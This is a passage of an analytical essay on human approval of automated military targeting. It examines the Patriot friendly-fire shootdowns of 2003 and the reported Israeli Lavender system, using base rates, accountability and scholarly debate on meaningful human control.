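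The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, most likely because it had lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into this battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. McCarthy, in an MIT thesis on the accident, points out that the battery relied on a single source of identification.

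Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British board gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may use different reference points, such as the symbol's first appearance and the last moment when firing would still help. The crew might have had time to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see if they had a full minute, but not if they had under ten seconds.

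The crew didn't necessarily need more information, however. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practiced with generic threats but not with false alarms. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

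The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence but, as far as the summary shows, did not require it, so in that sense they were free to refuse. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, and everything they had been taught supported firing.

### The F/A-18 over Karbala

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the computers in automatic mode. Patriot could still select targets but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

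On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley writes that radar interference had produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher did so. The missile searched for the reported ballistic missile, which didn't exist, and detected the F/A-18 instead.

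US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different official account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also mistook the aircraft for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The reports made both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches.

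If Hawley is right, nobody approved the engagement. The director gave an order whose effect he either did not know or had forgotten, and the system then fired by default. If Central Command is right, three groups of people approved it, and each took the others' agreement as evidence. But all three were relying on output from Patriot radars and software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. People in Maven's approval chain could likewise mistake agreement based on shared data for independent confirmation.

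The accounts may differ less than they seem to, since investigators could have treated the "ready" order as an order to launch. Unlike Central Command's summary, Hawley's account explains why operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. But he wrote it 13 years later and says that part of it is his own belief about what the crew knew.

### A rare mistake that made up a fifth of the shots

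The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon on military technology, reported that Patriot crews in Iraq trusted a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days they faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights.

About 60 Patriot units took part. If every unit had tracked every flight, they would have had about 2.5 million opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The real number was smaller, but the board still put it in the millions. Crews shot down two friendly aircraft, so by that measure the combination of crew and computer almost never failed.

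Errors were much more common among the targets an operator was asked to approve. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. Friendly aircraft were so common that misidentifying even a tiny fraction of them made them a large share of the targets. An operator who had heard only that the computer was nearly always right would have trusted a "hostile" symbol far too much.

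Pilots also had reason to be nervous. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one, but nobody was hurt.

### What changed, and what did not

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controls the larger air defence missiles in a war zone, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a better view of the airspace, but getting authorisation took too long to stop most ballistic missiles. In Hawley's view, the rule removed Patriot from the fighting. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule's effect on defence against them was never tested. It still applied when he wrote in 2017.

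The Defense Science Board wanted crews to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army planned a coordination centre to give the people deciding whether to fire a fuller picture than two soldiers in a van could have. But Hawley reported in 2007 that when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, the conditions that had led to the shootdowns, and simulated shootdowns, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews in the test had completed their training events without reaching the required standard.

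By 2017 instructors were teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley thought accepting that it could be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Crews still made similar mistakes in tests, particularly in situations they had not practised.

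Like the board, Hawley wanted better trained crews with more influence over the computer, but he doubted that people can watch a reliable machine for hours and then catch its one mistake within a minute. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Even so, he didn't want to abolish the automatic mode. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, an operator who insisted on judging each one might let some through.

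### Lavender

Patriot crews had little time because missiles are fast, whereas someone chose the reported time limit for Lavender, an Israeli system for finding suspected militants in Gaza.

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, that the Israeli military had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination. Democracy Now! gives the number as up to 37,000. The Conversation describes two related systems from the same reporting. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the military when a person Lavender had marked came home, often to their family.

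Lavender classifies people from data about them rather than recognising objects in images. Abraham writes that it gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Much of what applies to target recognition also applies to Lavender, including the trade-off in setting the threshold and the effect of rare targets. Suppose a million adults include 30,000 militants, and the software marks 90% of the militants and 1% of everyone else. More than a quarter of the people on its list will then be civilians.

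An operator checking Lavender's output can't rely on a quick look, as a gunner can when he sees that a box on his screen contains a rock. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group, so the operator has to read the intelligence about him, which takes longer. The right answer is also harder to define. A man may work for a government that Hamas runs and take no part in fighting. Software trained to find "members" could mark him correctly by the standard it was trained on, even though he is not a lawful target.

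According to Abraham's sources, early in the war officers received sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to find out why the system had chosen someone or examine the underlying intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and, before authorising a bombing, spent about 20 seconds on each target just to make sure the target was male.

That check could catch very few mistakes, because most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men too. A male teacher whom the software had mistaken for a fighter would always pass it. If ten in every 100 people wrongly marked were women, a perfect check of sex would catch only those ten, doing about as well as the hasty checker in the invented example.

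Abraham's sources also said the military knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names, made before the sweeping approval. A sample of that size can estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points. It is less certain whether the checkers used a sound definition of a militant, and whether the rate stayed at 10% when commanders changed the threshold to get more targets. If 10% of a list of 37,000 were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake.

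At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take 206 hours. Ten-minute checks would take nearly 6,200 hours, which 17 people working 12-hour days could complete in a month. Ten minutes may be too little to review an intelligence file, and suitable analysts may have been scarce, but an army fighting a major war could probably have found more staff. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* describes the idea behind the system as removing the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence, and if that was the aim, the checks were meant to be short.

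By this account, the officers had independent information but no duty to read it, and they had little time because someone had decided to limit it. It is less clear whether they were free to refuse. They could presumably have opened the files, but an officer who did so for every name would have approved far fewer targets than the others.

Karner notes in *Habsora* that the report cites "six unnamed sources" in Israeli intelligence, who may have described only their own units' practice, not the whole military's. Fortune (2024) and Longreads (2024) also carried the story, but they drew on the same interviews, so their coverage does not corroborate it.

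The Israeli military denied the main claims. In a statement published by the Guardian in April 2024, it called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives it could attack. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Those directives could have existed even if Abraham's sources were right, because officers under pressure don't always follow directives. But the two sides contradict each other about what the system was for.

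In December 2024 the New York Times reported, based on its own interviews with soldiers and officials, that the military had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and had turned to an unproven AI system to find more. This supports the claims about haste and scale but does not confirm the 20 seconds or the 10%. No audit or internal document that would settle either figure appears to be public.

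### Whether such approval is control

Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that automation has left air defence operators with little real control. In automatic mode, a Patriot operator can only veto an engagement, and has only a few seconds to do so. Bode and Watts think that even well-trained crews struggle to understand what such a system is doing, and that talk of "human error" distracts from how the technology shapes the decision.

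Their own cases include some evidence that people can do better. When the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the nearby frigate USS Sides received the same radar data. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, but it shows that a few minutes can be enough for a person to reject a wrong classification.

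Other scholars think control does not lie only with the last person to approve. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, argued in 2019 that control is spread across the whole process of planning an attack. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates chosen by others may never see the target, but few people would say that nobody controlled the strike. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. These conditions can be met without anyone pressing a button to approve the strike, and pressing one does not ensure that they are met.

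Their approach is more useful than counting button presses, but Patriot still fails by that standard. The computer did not respond to the most important fact about the Tornado, that it was friendly. According to Hawley, the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" was not thinking about how the system behaved when it mattered.

Lavender is a harder case. If Abraham's account is accurate, senior officers knew the approximate error rate, chose the threshold and approved the lists anyway. They may have had considerable control, even though the officer with 20 seconds to approve a target had almost none. Such control does not make an attack lawful or right, but it makes it easier to say who should answer for it.

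### Who answers for a wrong approval

Nobody was punished for the Patriot shootdowns. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". The board listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the missing codes and the training, and most of them were the work of people who were far from the battery that night.

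In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted. The pilot's father, an Air Force veteran, told reporters he did not hold the "young men" responsible.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in the director's position a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had limited control. Iranian officials blamed an air defence crew in this way after it shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors. The general in charge said that if there was a mistake, "it was made by one of our members".

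Excusing the operator can also go too far if it leaves nobody responsible. Someone sent a battery to war without its IFF codes, and someone left the launchers in a state where a single order would let them fire automatically. If Abraham's sources are right, a commander also decided that officers need not read the intelligence before approving a man's death. That commander bears more responsibility than an officer who followed the instruction, but the officer still bears some, because nothing in the published account suggests that anyone forbade him to read the intelligence.
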